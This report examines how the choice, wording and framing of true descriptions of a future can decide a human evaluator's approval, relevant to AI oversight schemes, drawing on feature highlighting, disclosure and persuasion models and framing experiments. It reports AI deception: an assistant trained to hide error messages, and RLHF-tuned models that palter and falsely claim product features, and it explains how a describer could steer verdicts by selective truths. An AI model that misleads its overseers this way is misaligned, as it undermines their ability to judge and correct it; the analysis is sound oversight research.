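# Describing a Future to a Human Evaluator Without the Description Deciding the Verdict

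## Why a verdict on a future depends on how it is described

Some proposals for keeping advanced AI systems under human control leave the final decision to a person. The system predicts where several courses of action would lead and describes those futures. The person approves one, and the system brings it about. This is attractive because the system could be far better than people at prediction without deciding which outcomes are worth having. But the person judges only a description of the future, and any realistic future has a great many true descriptions. Some of them would lead a given person to approve that future, and others would lead the same person to reject it.

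In this report, the *evaluator* is the person who approves or rejects a future based on a description of it. The *describer* is the person or AI system that knows more about the future and chooses what to say about it. A *feature* is one fact about the future that a description can include or leave out, and a *frame* is a way of presenting given facts through wording, order, format or comparison. The *verdict* is the evaluator's approval, rejection or ranking. *Description-dependence* occurs when two true descriptions of the same future produce different verdicts.

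### Where people judge futures from descriptions

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an early version of the arrangement, which *Tools versus agents* sets out. An "agent" AI calculates which action would maximise some quantity and carries it out. A "tool" AI does the same calculation but then stops and gives the user a readable summary of the action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. In the post's example, a system tasked with preventing human suffering comes up with two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Nobody needs a careful description to choose between these. The example makes the scheme look better than it is, because a single feature settles the choice, whereas the plans that people would really have to deliberate over mix good and bad.

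People who work with software agents already approve plans based on descriptions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in one of its steps, while an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A longer description therefore doesn't reliably help, because past a certain length the evaluator gets tired and takes in only some of the details.

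In *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. He argued that judging outcomes directly would require an overseer who could evaluate the entire future of the universe. Rating actions is certainly easier, but Christiano also tells the overseer to give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences, so the overseer still needs a picture of those consequences.

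People whose judgments are used to train AI systems may also have only a partial view. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, and the system is trained towards the ones they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that earlier theory assumed raters see everything that happened, whereas a system that browses the web or runs programs does much of its work out of their sight. Some researchers would also use hypothetical situations to find out what people want. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong proposes that an AI estimate how a person would react to a vast number of short prompts, such as a friend's question or an email, and infer their preferences from those reactions. He expects the answers to contradict one another, partly because different phrasings call up different mental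 models of the same issue.

### Why no description is complete

In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes a complete specification of a possible world, which settles every fact in it, from a goal, which is a partial description that a great many complete worlds would satisfy. People use "a future" for both. An evaluator approves a partial description, but the future that occurs is one of the complete worlds.

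A future contains far more than any description of it can include. Suppose a future has eight billion people and the describer writes one sentence about each. An evaluator who reads a sentence every five seconds, eight hours a day, would finish in about 3,800 years, knowing only one thing about each person and nothing about how they are governed. So the describer has to select, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features from a list of just 100.

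An evaluator's patience alone would not make every future describable. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) asks whether a world could be terrible by our own standards in a way that nobody could convey to us. He thinks it must be possible, because only a finite set of things can be conveyed to us by description, and far fewer can be conveyed without fundamentally changing our values.

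The evaluator also does not know which facts exist, and so cannot simply ask for the missing ones. *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (Oxford University Press, 2017) distinguishes questions people can ask but never answer, such as whether the number of *T. rex* that ever lived was odd or even, from questions they cannot even pose, whose answers might matter a lot. Armstrong makes a similar point in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, using nonsense words to imagine a future age whose great political dispute is over whether "FLOOBS" may restrict the use of "BLARGS". An evaluator who has no concept of the practice on which a future society rests cannot ask about it the way they could ask about privacy.

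The describer may also be unaware of a harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that designs a new compound whose destructive properties nobody expected. The harm comes from facts about the world that the system does not know, so even the most forthcoming describer could not have mentioned it.

### A future with six features

Take an invented future, and suppose that a number can express how much each of its features matters to one particular evaluator.

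| Feature | What it consists of | Worth to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Medicine has ended the major diseases | +5 |
| Long life | Most people live to 120 | +4 |
| Wealth | Every household has a comfortable income | +3 |
| Work | Few people have a job that anyone needs done | −2 |
| Privacy | Machines record every conversation | −4 |
| Self-government | No election can remove the people in charge | −5 |

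The total is +1, so an evaluator who knew all six features would narrowly approve. If the description has room for only three features, and the evaluator adds up the three they read, there are 20 possible descriptions, all of them true. Ten have a positive total and ten have a negative total, but none has a total of +1. The totals range from +12, for health, long life and wealth, to −11, for work, privacy and self-government.

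The split is even because the descriptions come in pairs. The three features that one description leaves out make up another, equally true description, and the two sums add up to +1. In this example, one sum in each pair is always positive and the other negative, so exactly one description in each pair wins approval.

Even when a description has room for five of the six features, the choice of which one to omit decides the verdict. Omitting any good feature makes the sum negative (−4, −3 or −2), and omitting any bad one makes it positive (+3, +5 or +6).

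All this depends on the future being closely balanced. If the three bad features were worth only −1 each, the total would be +9, and 19 of the 20 short descriptions would come out positive, all except the one that lists only the bad features. A describer who picks features at random is unlikely to make a plainly good future look bad. But when every selection gives the same verdict, the evaluator also has little to decide.

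Adding up the values of separate features is a simplification, and it probably understates how much an omission can distort the verdict, because real features interact. Living to 120 under rulers whom nobody can remove may be worth much less than +4, or even have negative value. In that case, a describer who leaves out the lack of self-government removes a bad item from the list and also makes the long life seem more valuable than it is.

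### Four ways to move a verdict

So far, this section has covered only the effect of leaving features out of a description. A verdict can also change while the list of features stays the same, because of the wording, the evaluator's guesses about what the list leaves out, or a change in the evaluator's own values.

The wording of a description can change the verdict. Suppose a description covers long life, wealth and self-government, and the evaluator's scores for the three add up to +2, so they approve. On self-government, the describer could write "a permanent council governs" or "nobody can ever vote the rulers out", and both are true of the same arrangement. If the harsher phrase leads the evaluator to score it −8 instead of −5, the total falls to −1 and they reject the future.

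In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong cites a 1950 poll that asked Americans whether "communist" journalists should be free to report from the United States. Only 36% agreed, but 73% did when the pollsters first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union. The order of the questions is part of the frame, and changing it doubled approval. *AI-megeddon*, a piece from behavioural scientists at the University of Stirling, argues that the human feedback used in AI alignment is survey data and has the same faults. Economists who measured preferences by questionnaire found that answers shift with superficial changes to a question and shift too little when the substance changes. I think the second fault is too easy to overlook. Doubling the amount of surveillance in a future might change an evaluator's verdict less than giving the surveillance a new name.

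A describer can influence the verdict without intending to. Language models can alter, omit or add information even when they are only asked to summarise a text, and *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines how their summaries change the text's framing.

Then there are the guesses. An evaluator who reads only about health, long life and wealth must assume something about work, privacy and politics, if only that they stay much as they are today. Lang and colleagues give this a simple form. In their model the evaluator rates what they observe by its expected value under their own beliefs:

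$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here *o* is what the evaluator observes, *s* is a full course of events that could have produced it, *G(s)* is how good that course of events really is by the evaluator's standards, and *B(s | o)* is the probability the evaluator assigns to *s* after observing *o*. Their example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the installation failed and the assistant hid the message, or the assistant never touched the system. If the user takes the absence of an error as a good sign, training on the user's ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors.

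The verdict depends on *B* as much as on *G*, so two evaluators with identical values can disagree because they fill the gaps differently. A warier evaluator would also ask why the describer chose these features, a question economists study in models of selective disclosure. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world and never directly on what the AI does. They mention, as a further problem, a system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the assets are growing. An AI that describes futures likewise always has a direct effect on what the evaluator observes.

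The last way differs from the others because the evaluator's standard itself changes. Armstrong wants his hypothetical prompts short so that the AI reflects a person's values and has little chance to change them. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), he thinks an agent could ask one question, perhaps two, before the person's attitude shifted and tainted the later answers. Christiano similarly worries that an overseer who reflects for a very long time may come to care less about the real world or decide that it is a simulation. He considers a few hours of thought at a desk much safer.

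It is not obvious whether such a change is damage or learning. A reader of Armstrong's post asked whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones. Suppose that after an afternoon with the description, our evaluator counts the loss of privacy as −1 instead of −4. The total for the whole future rises from +1 to +4, and a complete list of features would not bring it back down. The evaluator may have understood something about privacy, or the description may have worn them down.

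### What a rule against lying leaves open

Forbidding the describer to say anything false does not stop the description from deciding the verdict. All 20 short descriptions of the invented future obey that rule, as do both descriptions of the permanent council. The rule also doesn't cover the evaluator's guesses, since the describer never asserted them, and a true account can change someone's values as readily as a false one.

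*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* shows how easy it is to overlook the choice among honest descriptions. In its example, an overseer who suspects a plan can ask the AI system to describe the plan's main side effects. The system then either answers honestly or hides the side effects, in which case the decision to hide them would appear in its cognition. But the question has many honest answers, and the system must select which side effects count as "main". The principle behind the example is more demanding, since the overseer would have to know everything the system knows. For a whole future, that would require the 3,800 years of reading.

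A stricter rule would forbid misleading as well as lying, and some evidence suggests the addition would matter. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured "paltering", the use of partial truths to mislead, as when a seller praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risks. They compared small Llama language models before and after RLHF in a simulated shop, where the customer could see only prices and relied on the assistant for the rest. After the training, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, and paltering had increased by 57.8%. Plainly false claims also rose. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, one model claimed the product had it in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8%. A ban on lying would cover those claims but not the paltering, which after training harmed customers more than any of the other misleading habits the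 researchers measured.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. On the two other tests, paltering increased by only 7.9% and 4.1%, the models tested are old and small, and another AI model did the labelling. Its labels usually matched the majority of human judges, but the judges agreed very little with one another. That disagreement is also a problem for a rule against misleading, because somebody has to decide when the describer has broken it.

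*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a scoring guide that counts withholding information as deception only when the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. Simply shortening an answer does not count. This is a sensible way to catch a describer who wants to deceive, but it does not help when the describer has no such intent, or when a search turns up what Armstrong calls "siren worlds", attractive futures with something terrible in them.

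A describer with no wish to steer the evaluator might have room for three features and list the most important first. The first two are health (+5) and self-government (−5), which cancel out. Long life (+4) and privacy (−4) are equally important, so either could take the third place. The evaluator approves the future if the describer picks long life and rejects it if the describer picks privacy.

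## Choosing which features to show

Even when no features tie in importance, showing the most important ones may be the wrong rule for a describer who only wants to inform. If the evaluator already assumes that a future society will have hospitals, a sentence about hospitals takes up room without improving their understanding of that society, however much they care about them.

Guo and Spiess (2026) formulate this choice as a mathematical problem in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their setting, an algorithm has access to everything in a job application or medical file and highlights a few items for the manager or doctor making the decision. If we replace the file with a future, the algorithm corresponds to the describer and the manager or doctor to the evaluator.

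### The highlighting model

We can write a future as a list of *d* features, *X* = (*X*₁, …, *X*_d). The describer sees all of them, but the evaluator can take in at most *k*. A highlighting policy σ is a rule that assigns to every possible future a set *I* of at most *k* features to show. The evaluator learns which features are in *I* and their values, *X_I*. The features shown can differ between futures, unlike the boxes on a standard form.

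Guo and Spiess assume that the evaluator knows in advance how likely every combination of features is (the distribution *P*). What the evaluator concludes from a description then depends on how they read it. A *naive reading* uses only the values shown:

$$\hat P^{N}(X) = P(X \mid X_I)$$

A *sophisticated reading* also takes into account that the describer chose these features:

$$\hat P^{S}(X) = P(X \mid X_I,\ \sigma(X)=I)$$

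The added condition rules out every future for which this describer would have shown other features. Suppose a hiring algorithm highlights an applicant's languages and hobbies. A naive manager assumes the applicant's work history is average. A sophisticated manager knows that the algorithm highlights a strong work history whenever there is one, and so concludes that this applicant doesn't have one.

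The evaluator then picks the action with the lowest expected loss, where the loss ℓ(*a*, *x*) measures how bad action *a* is if the future is really *x*. The describer looks for the policy with the lowest average loss over all the futures that might come up:

$$R(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat a, X)\big]$$

Here *â* is the action that the evaluator chooses after reading.

In most of the examples, the action is a guess at the whole list of features and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. This loss is relevant to approving or rejecting a future because a describer often does not know how much weight an evaluator gives each feature. Suppose the evaluator's score for a future is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights of limited overall size. Guo and Spiess show that the largest possible squared error in that score is then the sum of the squared errors in the features.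 So a describer who does not know the weights can aim for an accurate picture and leave the weighing to the evaluator, but only if the features do not interact.

### Policies that work as codes

The best policy for a sophisticated reader can be terrible for a naive one. In one of Guo and Spiess's examples, a case has two features and the describer may show only one. Feature A is 0 or 1. Feature B is 0 or some odd number, say 9. All four combinations are equally likely. The describer shows A when A + B is odd and B when it is even.

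A sophisticated reader who knows this rule always recovers both features. If they see "A is 1", they know the sum is odd, so B must be 0. A naive reader who sees "A is 1" learns nothing about B and guesses its average, 4.5, for a squared error of 20.25. When the describer shows B, the naive reader guesses 0.5 for A, for a squared error of 0.25. The naive reader's average loss is therefore 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the describer always showed B. Replacing 9 with larger odd numbers widens this gap without limit.

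Designing for naive readers can also leave sophisticated readers worse off. If each feature is either 0 or 9, a naive reader does equally well whichever one the describer shows, so always showing A is optimal for naive readers. That policy gives a sophisticated reader an average loss of 20.25, which a rule like the one above would reduce to zero.

Such a policy is a code, in which the choice of feature carries most of the message. A person reading about a future would have to know the code to understand the description, and would be unlikely to guess that the describer had added numbers and checked whether the sum was odd.

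The best policy for sophisticated readers is also hard to find. Guo and Spiess prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when every feature is a yes or a no and the describer may show only one. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. With *d* such features, there are 2*d* + 1 possible messages, because the describer can show any one feature as a yes or a no, or show nothing. A sophisticated reader takes a message to mean that the future is one of those for which the describer sends it. The describer must therefore sort all possible futures into groups that call for similar verdicts, and moving one future into a group changes what that group's message conveys about the others. The proof shows that a method for solving this problem could also divide a set of points into the two tightest clusters, which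 was already known to be NP-hard.

This difficulty does not arise with naive readers, because their conclusions do not depend on σ. For each future, the describer can try every permitted set of features, work out what a naive reader would conclude from each, and keep the best. With 43 features and a limit of three, there are 13,288 sets to try. With a limit of ten, there are about 1.9 billion sets of exactly ten, so for longer descriptions Guo and Spiess use a greedy method that adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that reduces the loss most.

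Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. Under any given policy, a sophisticated reader who knows the policy and the distribution *P* does at least as well on average as a naive one. Evaluators also know things that the describer cannot see. Guo and Spiess prove that this private knowledge never raises a sophisticated reader's average error, but their proof does not carry over to naive readers.

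When features are yes-or-no and independent, the best policy for a naive reader is to show the features that differ most from what the reader expected. Suppose each feature on a long list has a 20% chance of being present, and the describer has room to show a tenth of the list. By Guo and Spiess's formulas, the average squared error per feature is 0.144 if the describer always shows the same tenth, and 0.096 if the describer shows surprises to a naive reader. The error falls to 0.080 for a sophisticated reader, who can infer that many of the features not shown must be absent.

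### Ten features against forty-three

Guo and Spiess tried several policies on American Housing Survey data covering 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, with 44 characteristics of each, including its value. The reader was a calculation, not a person. It started from the average home and adjusted its estimate of each hidden characteristic using that characteristic's correlations with the ones shown. The describer could never show the home's value. Half the loss came from errors about the value and half from errors about the other characteristics. The loss is 1 when the describer shows nothing.

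| Features shown | Same features for every home | Features picked for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ten features picked for the particular home gave the simulated reader a better picture of it than all 43 did. When the algorithm could stop as soon as the next feature would make that picture worse, it typically stopped at about 25 features, with a loss of 0.13.

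An example from Guo and Spiess shows how a true fact can make an evaluator's beliefs less accurate. Suppose a future may contain one of two harms or neither, but never both, and the three possibilities are equally likely. The evaluator starts with a one-in-three belief in each harm. The future actually has neither, but the describer has room to report only one absence. If the describer truthfully reports that the first harm is absent, the evaluator's belief in the second rises from one in three to one in two, and their total squared error rises from 0.22 to 0.25. Reporting both absences would have reduced the error to zero.

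Guo and Spiess similarly explain the housing result by saying that features with little bearing on the price add noise to the reader's estimate. I think selection also helps because their algorithm picks features by checking the reader's estimate against the home's actual price. When the reader sees all 43 features, their estimate is off by whatever those features cannot predict. The algorithm can reduce that error by choosing features that pull the estimate towards the actual price. If a home is worth more than its features suggest, the algorithm can show its large plot and omit its old heating system. A describer could use the same method to pull the estimate towards a false price. So the ten-feature result shows how much selection can change an estimate, and the reader benefits only because the algorithm's target was the actual price.

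Two further results should make a describer of futures cautious. Showing each home's most unusual features is the best rule when features are independent, but it did worse than the best fixed list at every length from one feature to ten. A simulated sophisticated reader also did slightly worse than the naive one on the real homes, with a loss of 0.44 against 0.39 when the describer showed one feature. On artificial homes drawn from the statistical model, the sophisticated reader did better, which matches the theory. Guo and Spiess attribute the difference to the model's imperfect fit to real housing. An evaluator who reasons about why the describer chose these features, but is wrong about which futures are possible, may likewise do worse than one who takes the features at face value.

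### Showing people less

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, tested selective disclosure on people. Their policy decides, case by case, whether to show a person some extra information before they judge. It does so by estimating the value of that information:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x)$$

Here *r*₀(*x*) is the chance that people get case *x* wrong without the information, and *r*₁(*x*) is the chance with it. The best policy shows the information where this value is highest, up to whatever limit applies, and never where it is negative.

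Showing people extra information often makes their decisions less accurate. In recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time on their own and about 76% when they always saw a machine-learning model's answer. Giacchetta and colleagues applied a learned policy to these records that showed the answer for at most 30% of emails, and accuracy was about 81%. For noisy photographs, the extra information raised average accuracy from about 77% to 85%. They also tried a simpler policy that showed the information in the most uncertain cases. On the emails, it never beat showing nothing, because the model's answer doesn't necessarily help in hard cases.

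They then ran two user studies with 545 participants in total. Each person judged 20 emails or 20 photographs and could receive the model's advice on at most 6 or at most 14 of them. The learned policy chose when to show the advice to some participants, and the others chose when to request it. People judged the photographs more accurately under the policy (80% correct against 77%), but there was no significant difference for the emails (82% against 83%). One reason may be that people followed advice on the emails less often when the policy supplied it (85% of the time) than when they had requested it (96%). If everyone had followed the policy's advice on the emails, accuracy would have been 85%.

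An evaluator might therefore give less weight to a well-chosen feature because they did not ask about it. But these studies differ from describing futures in two ways. The extra information was a suggested answer or a short list of possible answers, and the policy determined only whether to show it, not which part to show. Training the policy also required emails already known to be fraudulent or legitimate, and nobody has a comparable set of futures with known correct verdicts.

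### When silence counts as bad news

All of this assumes that the describer shares the evaluator's goals. Guo and Spiess give both parties the same loss function, and acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive people by not highlighting what matters most. They still prefer highlighting to a written summary, because a highlighted item is a real entry in the file that the reader can verify. But the features of a future are predictions, which the evaluator cannot verify before approving that future.

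Suppose the describer wants approval whatever the future is like, but may not lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a famous argument that this should not matter. In its example, a seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 and know that the seller has counted. The seller may not lie either, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

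A seller with 100 apples in his box labels it, because otherwise buyers would pay him only the price of an average box. The best unlabelled box now has 99 apples, so its seller labels it too, and so on until only the empty boxes have no label. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman shows that it happens even with a monopolist whom the buyer will never meet again, where one would most expect to be misled.

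Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of the data about his product but cannot misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything. If this carried over to futures, an evaluator could make a self-interested describer harmless by treating every gap in the description as bad news.

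The argument depends on strong assumptions, however. Grossman assumes that communication costs next to nothing, that buyers can check the seller's statements afterwards for free, and that they know the seller knows the facts. Milgrom adds that buyers must be able to detect concealment, which means being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying a salesman who has an unknown number of facts, but doesn't explore that case.

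An evaluator can take in only so much about a future, and Milgrom works out what happens when a buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts. The salesman shows the *k* most favourable, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. This inference is sound but not very informative. In the six-feature future, an evaluator who read about health, long life and wealth would infer that each missing feature is worth at most +3. The rulers could still be rather good, or they could be impossible to remove. Even this inference depends on the buyer knowing *N* and on the facts being interchangeable, like repeated tests of one product.

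Evaluators of futures rarely know *N*, let alone which features it counts. The apple buyer notices a missing label because every box contains some number of apples, but nothing in a description of a future shows that a feature is missing. General suspicion does not help much, because an evaluator who assumed the worst about everything left out would reject every future, including the best one available.

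Silence about a feature is also weaker evidence of bad news when the describer might not know the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether he is silent because the result was bad or because the test was inconclusive.

Suppose half of all futures have a certain good feature, and the describer knows whether it is present in 80 cases out of 100. The describer mentions the feature whenever it knows the feature is present, which happens in 40 cases, and is silent in the other 60. Ten of those 60 futures have the feature, so an evaluator who hears nothing should put its chance at 17%. If the describer knew in only 20 cases out of 100, the right figure after silence would be 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%. An evaluator who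 assumes the describer knows in 20 cases when it actually knows in 80 will therefore put the chance at 44% instead of 17%. That mistake is easy to make when the describer is an AI system built to predict better than people.

### Persuading a rational judge

Even if the evaluator knows everything the describer knows, the describer may still get its way by choosing what to find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor and a judge. Before any investigation, both believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed the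 investigation.

Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation, and would convict only the 30 guilty defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of those 60 defendants is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge convicts them all (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in a tie). She knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor set out to maximise convictions, and she makes no error of reasoning.

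She also gains nothing from the investigation. She would have been right 70 times out of 100 by acquitting everyone. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is again 70.

The only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with. If an evaluator begins with a probability *p* that a future is good and approves once that probability reaches a higher threshold *t*, the describer can win approval at most this often:

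$$\frac{p}{t}$$

With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, this gives the 60% in the example. An evaluator who demanded 90% confidence would approve at most 33 futures in 100, and only about three of those would be bad. So a stricter standard protects the evaluator even when the describer controls the investigation. Much of the problem comes from the all-or-nothing verdict, because the describer can get some bad futures approved by raising the evaluator's confidence just to the threshold. If the evaluator instead scored each future in proportion to their belief that it was good, no choice of investigation could raise the average score.

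An AI describer is in the prosecutor's position when it decides which simulations to run and which questions to address with them. The evaluator is probably worse off than the judge, though, because the judge's calculation requires knowing the possible states of the world and how often the investigation is wrong. *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's forum post applying the model to persuasive AI, includes the objection that in most cases nobody could define the set of possible world states. An evaluator without that knowledge can do worse than with no information at all. If the judge wrongly trusted an investigation that accused everybody, she would convict all 100 defendants and be right 30 times.

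### Whether people discount what they are not told

Grossman and Milgrom assume that buyers are very suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether real people are. In their game, a sender knew how good something was and could either report it verifiably to a receiver or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. An earlier version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* gives this failure of inference as the reason businesses volunteer so little about their products.

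The receivers had a much easier task than someone judging a future, because only one fact was at issue and they knew what kind of fact it was. Many of them still read too naively, so it would be optimistic to expect sophisticated reading from an evaluator who faces a hundred possible features and does not know most of them. This supports the advice to design for naive readers when the describer shares the evaluator's goals, but it also means that a describer with other aims can leave things out with little penalty.

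Feedback seems to help, but it is hard to provide when people are evaluating a future. In the laboratory, Jin and colleagues could let people play again and see what had been withheld. An evaluator who approves a future may wait decades to learn what the description left out, and by then the decision may be impossible to reverse.

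## Wording the same facts differently

A describer who left nothing out would still have to choose words, an order and a layout. It seems obvious that these choices should not affect the verdict. An evaluator who approves a future after reading one description should also approve it after reading another that states the same facts.

Decision theorists call this requirement *description invariance*. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), apply it to any two descriptions that a person would, on reflection, regard as describing the same problem. If we write *D* ~ *D′* for two such descriptions of a future, and *V* for the evaluator's verdict, the requirement is

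$$D \sim D' \;\Rightarrow\; V(D) = V(D')$$

Two descriptions of the same facts should get the same verdict, even if the evaluator sees only one of them and never thinks about the other. Theorists have weakened several other axioms of rational choice to fit what people do. Tversky and Kahneman note that these theorists have all kept this requirement, usually without stating it.

An evaluator can approve one of the 20 short descriptions of the six-feature future and reject another without violating invariance, because the descriptions report different facts. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, distinguishes this kind of variation, *emphasis framing*, from *equivalency framing*, in which only the presentation changes. He cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% studied emphasis and about 20% equivalency. Much of the research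 called "framing" is therefore about which features to show.

### The disease problem

The best-known test of invariance is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the US was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes, assuming that the scientific estimates were exact. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

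| Frame | Certain programme | Chose it | Risky programme | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

In both versions, the certain programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead, and the risky programme is the same gamble. Most students chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

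Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with *prospect theory*. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. "Saved" invites the reader to start from 600 deaths and count upwards, while "die" invites them to start from 600 living people and count downwards. A later estimate of the curve, which Kühberger reports, values a gain of *x* at about *x*^0.88. Leaving out the theory's separate treatment of probabilities, the four programmes come out as follows:

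$$200^{0.88} \approx 106 \;>\; \tfrac{1}{3}\,(600^{0.88}) \approx 93$$

$$-(400^{0.88}) \approx -195 \;<\; -\tfrac{2}{3}\,(600^{0.88}) \approx -186$$

The certain programme has the higher value in the first line and the lower value in the second. The theory also weights losses about twice as heavily as gains, but this multiplies both sides of the second line by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order.

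Any comparison in a description of a future sets a reference point. A future in which people live to 90 is a gain compared with today and a loss compared with a future in which they live to 120. If the first future also carries some risk, the choice of comparison could affect whether the evaluator wants to take that risk.

Expertise does not seem to reduce the effect of wording much. In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery killed 10 patients in 100 at the outset but left more alive after five years than radiation did. Only 18% of people preferred radiation when the statistics were given as numbers of survivors, but 44% did when the same statistics were given as numbers of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

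How a describer divides up a decision can also matter. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices on the same page. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of people took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss. Yet the popular pair, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, is worse than the unpopular one, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. An evaluator who approves a future one policy at a time could likewise end up with a package they would never have picked as a whole.

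### How large and how reliable the effect is

Later studies confirm the effect of wording in the disease problem but find it smaller. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in units of the spread within them. The original experiment had a *d* of 1.13 and the replication had a *d* of 0.60, which corresponds roughly to the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and hardly differed between countries or between the laboratory and the internet.

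*Online panels in social science research* reports tests of the same problem in online samples, which also found gaps well below the original one. Kühberger and colleagues' 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies found this too.

| Participants | Chose the certain option: "saved" | Chose the certain option: "die" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Meta-analysis of 1999 | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
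| Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 74% | 41% | 33 points |
| Members of Prime Panels who passed a screening test | 64% | 37% | 27 points |

A gap of 22 points means at least 22 people in 100 would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. Having seen the problem before did not protect the online participants. Kühberger also finds no consistent link between people's thinking style and how easily a frame sways them, and skill with numbers makes little difference. It would therefore be hard to recruit evaluators who are immune to framing.

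Published studies often exaggerate effects because null results go unpublished. A meta-analysis that corrected for this still put the average effect for framing tasks at 0.52, higher than an uncorrected estimate of 0.31 from twenty years earlier. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants, and found an average effect of 0.50 when different people saw the different frames. They also found signs of publication bias. Their result is probably the most relevant to verdicts on futures, which are at least partly moral judgments.

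Worry may strengthen the effect. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, put the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries during the first months of the pandemic. The effect was larger than in normal times, and larger among people who reported more stress or more concern about the virus. But it was unrelated to whether people said they followed safety measures, which suggests that wording that changes questionnaire answers does not necessarily change behaviour.

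Other kinds of framing are much weaker. Kühberger finds that whether a health campaign stresses the benefits of a check-up or the dangers of skipping it has an effect on persuasion of only about 0.10. In a meta-analysis of food studies, positive wording strongly improved attitudes (0.82) but barely changed what people intended to do (0.05). The weak effect on intentions is only partly reassuring, because an evaluator approves a future by stating a judgment and the AI system then acts on it, so there is no later step at which the effect of wording could fade.

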